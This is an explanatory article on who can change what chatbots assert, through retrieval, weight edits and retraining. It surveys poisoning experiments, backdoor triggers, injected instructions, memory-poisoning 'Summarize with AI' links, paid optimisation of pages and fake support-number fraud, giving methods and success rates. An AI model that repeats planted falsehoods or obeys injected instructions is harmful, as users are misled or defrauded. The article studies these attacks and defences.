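# Who can change what a language model asserts: access and cost across retrieval, weight edits and retraining

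## What does it take to change what a deployed model says?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. Its developer trains it by running it through an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit that text. The weights stay fixed after training, but facts go out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give an example from football in *Memory vs. Context?*. The statement that Argentina are the men's world champions was true from 2022 and became obsolete with the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final may well still make it.

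A company can update a deployed model's answers by having the model look things up when a user asks a question (retrieval), changing its weights directly (a weight edit), or training it on newer text (retraining). Each method lets different people influence the answers. An outsider with a website might influence retrieval, but someone who wants to edit a commercial chatbot's weights normally has to work for the company or break into its systems.

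### Where an answer comes from

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Tarrowby Bridge opened. The bridge is fictional, but say it opened in 1934, a parish history and a county survey both give that year, and hardly anyone else has written about it.

The chatbot's software puts together one long text, the context, for the model to continue. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions in ordinary language. One example, from the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise (NIST, 2025). The conversation so far comes next, along with passages from any documents the software has found by searching. The model's weights then give every possible next word a probability based on the whole context, and the software picks from the likely ones.

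The bridge's opening year, 1934, can come from the parish history, if the search found it, or from the weights, if the training text contained the date and the model retained it. If neither happened, the model may still give a year, which may be wrong even if nobody planted false information. The system prompt matters less for facts like this. The company that runs the chatbot can rewrite the prompt at will and so alter every conversation, but it would not normally list bridges' opening years there.

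### False facts, injected instructions and backdoors

Suppose someone now wants chatbots to answer 1927, which is the wrong year. The direct way is to state that year in material a model will draw on, so that the model repeats it. Security researchers call this poisoning. *ToxicRAG* (2026), an experimental study of poisoning, describes the planted text as declarative misinformation, meaning that it simply asserts the falsehood. Poisoning is the main subject here, and it is distinct from two related techniques that use many of the same access points.

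An injected instruction is text that gives the model an order. For example, a page on Tarrowby Bridge could include a line telling any AI system that reads it to recommend a particular hotel. According to NIST, these systems are vulnerable because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. Injected instructions are easier to detect than false statements. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms. A false sentence giving 1927 differs from the true one by only two digits and contains no instruction for such a detector to find.

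A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. When asked about the bridge, a model with a backdoor might give 1934 to nearly everybody and 1927 only to users whose question includes an odd phrase. Testers miss backdoors because their questions lack the trigger and the model performs normally on everything else, as Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. The trigger can also be a string that occurs nowhere else in the training text, so that nothing there contradicts the planted behaviour. A false year planted without a trigger, however, has to outweigh every true mention of the bridge. The number of documents that suffices for a backdoor may therefore be a poor guide to the number needed to change a fact.

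### Three routes, step by step

Retrieval begins with publication. Whoever runs a website decides what goes on it, though on a forum or wiki the members write the text and the platform decides what stays up. A search operator then indexes the pages by using a crawler to copy them into a searchable store. Site owners can block this step but have little other control over it. According to Google's guide for website owners, which the trade publication PPC Land (2026) dates to May 15, 2026, a page is eligible for Google's AI features only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show an extract from it, and if the site is included in those features. According to a separate page of Google's documentation, a page that meets every requirement may still not be crawled, indexed or served.

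The search operator also controls ranking. Google says its AI features use the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. The model also issues related queries, so a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A system that searches a fixed collection, such as a firm's own files, can be simpler. In the standard design that Zou and colleagues describe, one encoder *f* turns the question *Q* into a list of numbers, and another encoder *g* does the same for each text *T*. The retriever scores each text by how similar the two lists are, S(Q,T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)), and passes on the *k* texts with the highest scores. The chatbot operator's software then places these texts in the context, and the model writes its answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User agent may also bypass the index and open a web page directly when a user's question calls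 for it.

A weight edit requires a copy of the model file. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but only the developer has the file of a closed one. The editor changes some of the weights so that the model answers questions about Tarrowby Bridge with a false year, 1927. An outsider must then distribute the altered file, typically through a model hub such as Hugging Face, whose operator sets the rules for uploads. A business or hobbyist must also choose the file and run it. Only people who use that deployment get the false year; the original model answers as before. If the developer's engineers make the edit, the change can reach all of the developer's users, because the developer also controls distribution and deployment.

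Retraining, like retrieval, starts with text that somebody has written. The developer or a crawling organisation collects it, or the developer buys it from a vendor. Developers collect text from many sources because training requires so much of it. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. Site owners can refuse to let their pages be collected for training and still allow them to be used in search. OpenAI, for example, uses OAI-SearchBot for its search features and GPTBot for text that may go into training, and a site can block either one without blocking the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same page about the bridge could be used in search and in training.

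The developer, or whoever compiled the dataset, next cleans the text and removes duplicates. Hershkovitz notes that cleaning can hurt the defender because it may remove small irregularities that would have revealed tampering. According to NIST, the model then trains first on raw internet text, next on sets of ideal answers, and finally on human comparisons of one answer with another. Strangers wrote most of the internet text. Annotators, contractors or staff supply the later sets, which Hershkovitz considers easier to influence because they are small and narrow, although getting access to them usually takes a job or a contract. Once the developer has chosen a model to release, taking down the original page changes neither the model's weights nor its answer.

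### Who has write access

Write access means the ability to place or change material that a model will later draw on, whether or not anyone granted that ability. Anyone can get some of it by posting a comment, editing Wikipedia, putting up a website or uploading a model to a hub. Some comes with a job or a contract, such as an engineer's ability to alter the weights or an employee's ability to file documents in the collection that the firm's chatbot searches. Other people get it by breaking into a website, a storage account or a developer's network.

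These categories depend on how a person got access, regardless of motive. A volunteer who corrects the bridge's year on Wikipedia uses the same open access as a vandal, and an engineer who falsifies it out of spite uses access that the employer granted. NIST notes that publishers of training datasets may supply a list of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. This is still open access, though it costs money, because the buyer hasn't broken into anything and anyone able to pay the fee could have done the same.

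NIST sorts attackers by what they control, and its scheme fits the routes well. Control of resources, such as web pages that a model reads while running, corresponds to retrieval. Control of the model corresponds to weight edits, and control of training data to retraining. NIST also lists query access, the ability to question a model, which every user has. Querying alone changes only the user's own conversation, but it can change what the model says to others if the developer updates the model from what users type. Microsoft did this with Tay, a chatbot that it released on Twitter in 2016 and took down in less than 24 hours after users poisoned it.

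### The chain of probabilities

A planted claim has to pass every step on its route, and one failure is enough to stop it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(asserted) = P(enters) × P(survives filtering or ranking) × P(reaches the model's answer process) × P(adopted)

Each factor is the chance that a claim passes that step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. P(asserted) is the chance that a user who asks the question gets the planted answer by that route. Zou and colleagues use two conditions that match the later steps in the chain. The retriever must select the false text, and the text must then lead the model to the false answer.

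| Factor | Retrieval | Weight edit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(enters) | The search operator crawls and indexes the page | The altered file gets onto a hub or into a developer's storage | A crawler collects the text, or the developer buys it |
| P(survives filtering or ranking) | The operator's ranking places the page near the top | The hub's or developer's checks let the file through | The developer's filters keep the text |
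| P(reaches the model's answer process) | The chatbot's software runs a search and puts the passage in the context | A company runs the file in the service that the user asks | The developer trains on the text and releases that model |
| P(adopted) | The model repeats the claim | The altered weights yield the false year for the user's wording | The model has learned the claim firmly enough to repeat it |

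In this example, one web page says that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927 and another says that the capital of France is Lyon. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for retrieval and are not estimates.

| Claim (invented numbers) | Enters | Survives ranking | Reaches the context | Adopted | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1927 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
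| The capital of France is Lyon | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.000018 |

The false year reaches the answer about one time in five, and the false capital about once in 55,000. Both pages are equally likely to be indexed, but a vast number of pages about France can outrank the one naming Lyon. Many chatbots would also answer such a question without searching, and if the false passage were retrieved, it would probably appear alongside others naming Paris. Ranking accounts for a factor of 500 in the 12,000-fold gap, and adoption accounts for a factor of 9.

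In a real measurement, an experimenter has to subtract the rate at which the model gives the false answer with nothing planted, because a model that has no date for the bridge may answer 1927 anyway. The experimenter also has to account for people planting more than one page. If five pages each had an independent 0.216 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵ ≈ 0.70. But pages on one subject are seldom independent, because the same crawler and ranking system handle them all.

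### Obscure facts and famous ones

The invented 0.1 for adopting Lyon is probably too low if the false passage is the only one supplied. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about facts such as who directed or wrote a work, and preceded each question with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even on the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models followed it in at least 94% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 72%.

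An item's fame mattered more when the model gave its own answer before seeing the contradiction. Llama then adopted the false claim on 85% of the obscure items and 54% of the well-known ones. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. All these rates were measured under conditions that favour the falsehood, with no search and no competing passage.

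Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, on capital cities. Their prompts stated, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the true capital 30% of the time. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 31 models were more resistant to the false statement when the country was better known, but the largest model showed no such effect. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on what it had learned by 80 percentage points or more, so a figure for P(adopted) is hard to interpret without the prompt.

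The fact about Paris is better protected at the search stage, because a search can return so many other pages instead of the false one. The weights matter more when the model receives true and false passages together. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models shown conflicting passages preferred the one that agreed with their training. In *Task Matters* (2025), models asked to answer from their own knowledge did so more often when the supplied text was less plausible.

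Tarrowby Bridge has little of this protection. The year 1927 is as believable as 1934, only two sources contradict it, and the model's weights may not encode a date for the bridge. Honest disagreements over such details are also common enough that *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) could draw 1,094 test questions from verified conflicts between little-read web documents. It does not treat any one account as the sole truth. One local historian may date a bridge from its opening ceremony and another from its first traffic, so a planted year can look like an honest discrepancy.

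## How far can one web page or comment change an answer?

Someone whose only access is publishing a web page or posting a comment can supply text but can't make a search engine pick it or a model repeat it. Researchers have measured how often such text changes a system's answers by comparing the answers with and without it. Most used private copies of the system so that no real user would read the falsehood. In those tests, the planted text skipped some of the steps that a real page about Tarrowby Bridge would go through.

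### Five false texts among millions

Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the engineers' name for a model that answers from retrieved text. The attacker in their tests chooses a question and a false answer to it, such as Tim Cook for the question of who runs OpenAI. This attacker can't read the document collection or query the model. In the black-box version, which comes closest to an outsider's position, the attacker can't query or inspect the retriever either. But the attacker can add a fixed number of texts to the collection for each question. For n questions, the success rate is

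(1/n) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

Here Qᵢ is a question, Rᵢ is the false answer to it, D is the original collection, and G is the set of planted texts. E returns the *k* texts most similar to the question. 1[·] equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise.

A planted text must both reach the model and mislead it. The researchers tested the second condition by giving the model the text on its own, reasoning that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others. Attacks that met only one condition rarely worked. On the Natural Questions dataset, texts that only repeated the question filled every place in the retrieval results, but the model gave the false answer just 3% of the time. Text optimised to steer the model, without regard to retrieval, never got into the results and succeeded 2% of the time. A plain false account, with nothing added to help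 it get retrieved, took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

The full method did much better. The researchers planted five texts per question, tested 100 questions on each of three collections, and used Google's PaLM 2 to generate the answers.

| Collection | Drawn from | Original texts | Correct answers before planting | False answers after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
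| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | Web documents | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

They also tried seven other models, and the black-box success rate never fell below 88%.

Five planted texts among millions can change an answer because the model reads only the texts the retriever passes on, which here was five per question. On Natural Questions, about 96% of those were planted, so the model rarely had a true account to compare with the false one. When the retriever returned 50 texts instead, about a tenth were planted, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The success rate also fell, to between 52% and 72%, when the model worked as an agent, searching and reasoning in several steps. Rewording the user's question before the search helped less, lowering the success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.

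The damage was also narrow, since five planted texts changed the answer to only one question. The Natural Questions system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of its answers to them changed as a result.

Zou and colleagues put the texts directly into the collection, which sets P(enters) to 1 in the four-step chain, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could add them. They suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, run websites or, as an insider, add files to a firm's private collection. Their retriever also ranked texts by similarity alone, without the spam filtering or judgements of site quality that a web search operator might apply. The results therefore apply better to a chatbot with a poorly guarded document store than to a web search engine such as Google.

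### Adding true texts

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, on five collections. They then added five correct texts for each targeted question, and 30 in another version, to test whether the attacks worked as well when the collection held more true accounts. The percentages below are for black-box PoisonedRAG, with GPT-4o-mini answering from the five texts most similar to the question.

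| Collection | Original | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |

Even the starting figure for Natural Questions is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. The benchmark's researchers attribute the gap largely to the model that wrote the false texts. They used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and when they switched to GPT-4.1, the success rate rose to 84%. The rate also varied with the model that answered, from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash across the ten they tested.

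The drop across the table comes mostly from planted texts competing with true ones for places in the search results. In the original Natural Questions collection, a typical search returned just one text that supported the right answer. When more true texts were available, fewer planted ones reached the model, and those that did were contradicted by several texts that agreed with one another.

The size of the drop is harder to generalize to the web. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts, and the researchers put the targeted question at the start of each, which helped the true accounts get retrieved as much as the false ones. Real pages about Paris don't open with "What is the capital of France?", although there are far more than 30 of them. The benchmark is good evidence that true coverage protects an answer, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many pages that takes.

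Retrieving more texts helps little if the collection has few true ones on the subject. On the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks still worked when the retriever returned up to 30 texts, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. A search for 30 passages about Tarrowby Bridge would likewise find the parish history, the county survey and many passages about other bridges.

One attack held up better than PoisonedRAG. Each of its texts was written to work on its own and addressed the correct answer as well as the false one. The attack still succeeded on half of the Natural Questions items after the researchers added five true texts, and on 20% after they added 30.

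### The same few threads

To change an answer, an outsider has to get text onto a web page that the system will find. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, looked for pages where this is easy. A deep-research agent breaks a user's question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Outsiders can't predict its exact searches, which might make it hard to target.

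The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The questions fell into 11 clusters on topics such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software, investing in cryptocurrency and finding brunch. The researchers chose topics where people rely on community advice and where someone might gain from manipulation, so the questions don't represent what people ask in general.

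User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. Reddit supplied more than half of it in each case. More usefully for a manipulator, the same pages kept coming back. The researchers define the recurrence of a page *u* over a set of related questions *Q* as

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) ÷ (number of questions in Q)

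OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison cluster (ρ = 1). For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. STORM found 48 such pages on cancelling Comcast, but only one on weight-loss supplements, where health authorities and other sources dominated the results.

For the main test, the researchers chose the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often in a cluster. They wrote about 13 words promoting something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. Software between the agent and the search service added those words to the page's search snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words shown with a result, only when the agent's own searches returned the page. The researchers did not change the live web.

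### What the 38–51% figure measures

In the abstract, the researchers describe the planted content as "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports". In the introduction, they call the same range a mention rate that covers only cases where the search engine returned the altered snippet. Their results table shows that the introduction is correct.

Let E be the event that the agent receives the altered snippet and M the event that its report names the fictional item. No report named the item without E, so

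Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

| Agent | Received the snippet | Named the item, if it received the snippet | Named the item, all runs | Cited the altered page, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

The 38–51% range is the share of reports that named the fictional item among runs in which the agent received the snippet, because multiplying it by the share of runs in which the agent received the snippet gives the overall rate: 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307 for Co-STORM, 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.370 for STORM (published as 37.1%, a rounding difference) and 0.574 × 0.378 = 0.217 for OmniThink. Someone who asked one of these questions would therefore have seen the item in between 22% and 37% of reports. The citation rate is a separate measure, since a report can cite an altered Reddit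 thread for something true and leave out the fictional restaurant.

Even the lower range leaves out some of the steps a real comment would have to pass. E requires the page to come up in the search, but the software then guaranteed that the snippet contained the planted words. A real comment would have to survive moderation, wait for the search engine to index it and fall within the 25 words that the engine displays. If, for illustration, a comment managed all this one time in four, STORM's 37.1% would drop to about 9%. The researchers also chose their target pages from the agents' search records, which an outsider studying a commercial product wouldn't have.

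A second test avoided the snippet problem. The researchers placed about 130 words at the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per cluster, and let each agent cut and select the text as usual. The planted words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. The fictional item appeared in the reports from 18.8% of all Co-STORM runs, 30.7% of STORM runs and 18.3% of OmniThink runs. So a comment at the bottom of a long thread can change a report, as long as the comment stays up and the agent fetches the whole page.

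The subject also mattered. When STORM received a snippet promoting a fictional alternative to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance, it named the service every time, but it never named the fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues didn't test why, but they suspect that an unknown breakdown service blends into a discussion of alternatives, whereas an unknown coin stands out as suspicious.

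### A supplement that doesn't exist

The same researchers later ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. They adapted the questions from posts in online communities and kept those about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound they had made up.

Co-STORM received the text in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 of those 99 (46.5%), or 10% of all runs. The researchers describe this as the agent recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but they counted every report in which the name appeared, including any that warned against the compound.

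Nearly all of the decline from the main test came from retrieval. Co-STORM received the planted text about a third as often (21.5% versus 60.6%), but when it did, it was almost as likely to repeat it (46.5% versus 50.6%). The supplement questions were more varied, so a single page was less likely to be retrieved for many of them.

### Commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put the 176 questions to Google's and OpenAI's deep-research products and counted the citations. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). The researchers did not attack any commercial system, because they couldn't intercept the searches that the two companies run on their own servers and they judged it unethical to post falsehoods on the live web.

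Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service that it cited in answer to 19 questions. The video is therefore a plausible target, but we can't tell from a citation count whether Gemini would have repeated a sentence planted there. OpenAI's low count also doesn't prove that its product ignores Reddit, because an agent may read pages that it doesn't cite.

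The researchers tried a blunt defence on Co-STORM by blocking eight user-generated sites altogether. Another model rated the quality of its reports on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers warn that such scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is often what people want from Reddit.

### One live page

In February 2026, as a test, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an entirely invented page for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

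This test includes the steps that the laboratory studies skip. A search operator had to index and rank a real page, and the chatbots had to retrieve it, without help from the experimenter. The test also shows that the work can take very little time and no special access.

But an answer is easiest to change when its subject is invented. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable material a data void. Nobody had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating before, so no other page competed with Germain's or disputed it, and the models had learned no true answer that it could contradict. Even Tarrowby Bridge has a parish history and a county survey that could contradict a false claim. The wording of the question also makes a false answer more likely, because a user who asks for the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists has already accepted that there are some.

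A falsehood about an invented subject also reaches almost no one, because hardly anyone would ask about the subject without having heard of the page. To mislead many people, someone planting a falsehood needs a subject that people already ask about, and others have usually written about it too. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech point out that marketers and propagandists do try this.

### Moving a real business to first place

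A restaurant in a large city has many competitors, all of which appear on other pages. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), from the University of Queensland and Curtin University, asked whether, with such competition, changes to one retrieved page could put a chosen business at the top of a chatbot's recommendations.

The researchers used four requests: restaurants in a major city, wildlife-tour operators in a regional one, hotels in a European capital and vegan pizza in another. Two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each request, which gave eight combinations. For each combination, the researchers ran a live search, saved the full text of the pages it found and picked a real business to promote. The model hadn't listed that business in seven combinations and had ranked it third of three in the eighth.

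From then on, the model received the same saved pages in the same order every time instead of searching live. A second model edited one of those pages, and a third identified the business's new rank in the answer so that the second could try again. Each trial used only one of 23 editing techniques and allowed up to 20 attempts. It counted as a success if any attempt put the business in first place.

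The business came first in 62 of 124 trials. When the researchers replayed the unedited pages 20 times for each combination, 160 times in all, the business never came first. Since the pages and their order were fixed, chance variation in the model's answers can't plausibly explain the 62 first-place results.

The 50% rate is not directly comparable with the control replays, because a trial had up to 20 attempts and a control replay had one. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded at the first attempt, and in the four sets of trials that covered all 23 techniques, no first attempt worked on Sonnet 5. Caville and colleagues therefore replayed each of the 62 successful edits ten times in new sessions. The business kept first place in 80.5% of those replays (93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet). Multiplying the two rates (0.5 × 0.805) gives about 40%, a fair estimate of how often this amount of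 trial and error would produce an edit that works in the next user's session, provided the page is among those the model reads.

The choice of techniques also raises the 50% average, which combines two groups of trials. The researchers first tried all 23 techniques on two of the requests, and 43.5% of 92 trials succeeded. On the other two requests, they tried only eight techniques that had done well in the first group, and 68.8% of 32 trials succeeded.

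The content of the edits made a large difference. In the 92 trials, ordinary visible claims, such as an editorial verdict or a ranked list with the business at the top, succeeded in 10 out of 12 cases, compared with 2 out of 12 for visible instructions telling the model how to rank. Plain false statements are also harder to detect than injected instructions.

Changing one page can require access to someone else's website. The researchers edited the promoted company's own website in only two of the eight tests, both about wildlife tours. In the other six, the search had returned no page from the business itself that met their criteria, so they edited an independent blog or guide. A restaurant owner can't normally edit someone else's page, and would have to persuade the blogger, pay for a mention, or start a guide and get it to rank.

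### Well-covered and contested facts

The experiments cover different parts of the route from a published page to an answer.

| Test | Entering the index | Ranking and retrieval | Adoption by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues; benchmark by Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Similarity search in a fixed collection | Measured |
| Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech | Assumed | Google results for the host page | Measured in three open-source agents |
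| Germain | Live | Live | Live, for one invented subject |
| Caville and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Measured in two commercial models |

The benchmark is the only one of these tests that varies the amount of true material, and its results strongly suggest that a fact with one right answer is harder to displace when many pages state it. None of the tests planted a false page about a famous fact on the live web, so they don't show how often a chatbot would repeat a single page's claim that Lyon is the capital of France. The obstacle would probably be the search, since most models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments repeated even a falsehood about a well-known subject when they had no other passage.

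Answers to questions of opinion are easier to change, even when people have written a lot about the subject. Thousands of pages discuss the restaurants in a big city, but they don't agree on which is best, and no fact contradicts a page that names a new winner. The SIREN trials suggest that one retrieved page can be enough to decide the answer to such a question, but they don't show what happens when rivals publish similar pages. Caville and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the gains from optimising a page for chatbots could disappear once several publishers did it at the same time.

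The same caution applies to contested facts, such as the cause of a war or the safety of a drug, where organised groups publish on both sides. None of these experiments tested opposite claims planted by two parties or measured how long a planted claim lasts. Search results change and moderators delete comments, and the Cornell Tech researchers leave open how stable their target pages are.

Tarrowby Bridge has more sources supporting the right answer than the hot-dog example and fewer than the capital of France. The closest comparison is the original Natural Questions collection, where a typical search found one text supporting the right answer and PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time. Someone who wanted chatbots to say 1927 would start with a lower chance of success, because the benchmark's researchers could put their texts directly into the collection, while this person would first have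 to get a page indexed.

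## Who plants material for chatbots to find, and does it work?

Outside those experiments, businesses plant material to sell things, fraudsters to get people on the phone, and governments and their allies to spread propaganda. Investigators can count the pages these groups publish, but it's harder to find out whether the pages change what chatbots tell people.

Reports often fail to distinguish whether a chatbot cites a planted source, whether it repeats the source's claim, and whether the claim misleads a user. Suppose a page wrongly says that Tarrowby Bridge opened in 1927. A chatbot could cite the page as an example of a common mistake, or it could give 1927 as the answer without linking to any source. Neither answer would mislead a user who already knows the right year. Auditors can measure citation and repetition by questioning a chatbot, but they would have to study users to find out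 whether the claim misleads them.

### Firms that sell visibility

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the business of getting AI systems to retrieve, cite or recommend a client's content. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a client's ranking in ordinary search results. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how four GEO firms (Profound, AirOps, Goodie and AthenaHQ) work, based on their own websites and technical blogs.

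A GEO firm starts with a topic, such as office chairs, and uses a language model to generate questions that customers might ask. It repeatedly asks several chatbots these questions and records which brands they name and which pages they cite. The firm then writes text to match the questions and places it on the client's website and on outside sites that the chatbots tend to cite, such as Reddit. It keeps asking the questions to see whether the client comes up more often.

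Wen and colleagues divide the planted text into two parts, one for each of PoisonedRAG's two conditions. The firm chooses the part that gets the text retrieved, *b*, to maximise

J_boost(b) = E[Sim(q, b)]

Here *q* is a question that a user might ask about the topic, Sim is a similarity score of the kind that a retriever uses, and E is the average over all such questions. For the part that changes the answer, *c*, the firm maximises

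J_shift(c | b) = E[U(q, t; C(q))]

where *t* is the topic or product it is promoting, C(q) is the set of passages the model reads, and U measures how prominently the answer features the product. Neither expression has a term for whether the text is true.

Wen and colleagues don't regard GEO as inherently harmful. For example, a chair maker that publishes clear measurements on its own website improves a chatbot's answer. GEO becomes more deceptive when a firm posts praise on another site without saying who paid for it. Search engines label sponsored results, but a paid comment reaches the chatbot as ordinary evidence, and the user sees only a recommendation. In the most extreme cases, the product itself may be bogus. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents about a case in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products.

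One example from the middle of this range cost about US$80. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that a consultant put out a press release calling their own new book on search optimisation "bestselling". A syndication service sent it to hundreds of sites, including the Associated Press and Yahoo. When Edward Sturm, another consultant, then searched Google for bestselling books on the subject, the AI Overview recommended the book and cited the copies of the press release. The copies all repeated one author's description of their own work, but a system that counts agreeing sources could count them as independent confirmation.

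Sturm's demonstration is a single search. The firms have far more data, but a client's mentions can also rise because the developer updated the model or a competitor changed its website. A fair test would compare the client with similar brands that bought no help. Academic studies are better controlled but less realistic. Wen and colleagues compare five methods, four of which were tested on fixed collections. The fifth was tested on live chatbots, but with dummy websites that the researchers had set up for them to find. There is therefore little independent evidence about what a paying client gets.

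Some checks on planted falsehoods come from outside the technology. Sturm told Phan Nay that syndication services employ fact-checkers to catch egregious lies, and that the threat of being sued for libel or blacklisted by a search engine deters companies from spreading falsehoods. Fraudsters have less reason to worry about lawsuits or blacklisting.

### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

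Many assistants now save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to add themselves to these saved facts, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A web page offers a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

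This is an injected instruction, unlike the false statements in most of the other cases here, and it doesn't depend on a search engine. Its chance of success for one visitor is roughly

P(visitor clicks) × P(assistant saves the preference) × P(saved preference changes a later answer)

If it works, only that visitor's answers change, but the company could benefit even from questions unrelated to the original page. Taking the page down wouldn't remove the preference. The visitor would have to find and delete it in the assistant's settings.

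Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several requests concerned health or financial services, where bad advice can do serious harm. The most aggressive requests contained paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, one advertised as a growth hack for language models. With these tools, a company needs little more than a website and a plugin to try it.

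The figures of 50 and 31 count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multi-million-dollar contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is explicitly hypothetical. The report shows that ordinary companies are trying this, but not that any of them gained a customer from it.

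### False support numbers

Fraudsters have long put fake customer-service numbers on the web for people to find through search engines. A chatbot that searches the web can now pick out such a number and present it as the answer. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape (2025) described what it believed was the first real-world campaign to exploit this systematically. The fraudsters had put fake airline phone numbers on compromised government and university sites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo reported that such numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

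A larger count came in September 2026, when the security firm Vigilance Security described a campaign called Dark Sourcery. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the firm's researchers had detected attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day, and even after a site removed one, a copy in a web archive could still supply the false number.

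The researchers also called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir (*Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*). Globes adds that a professional-sounding call centre charged far more than the official rates. The calls confirm that the numbers belong to fraudsters, but don't show how many customers reached them through a chatbot.

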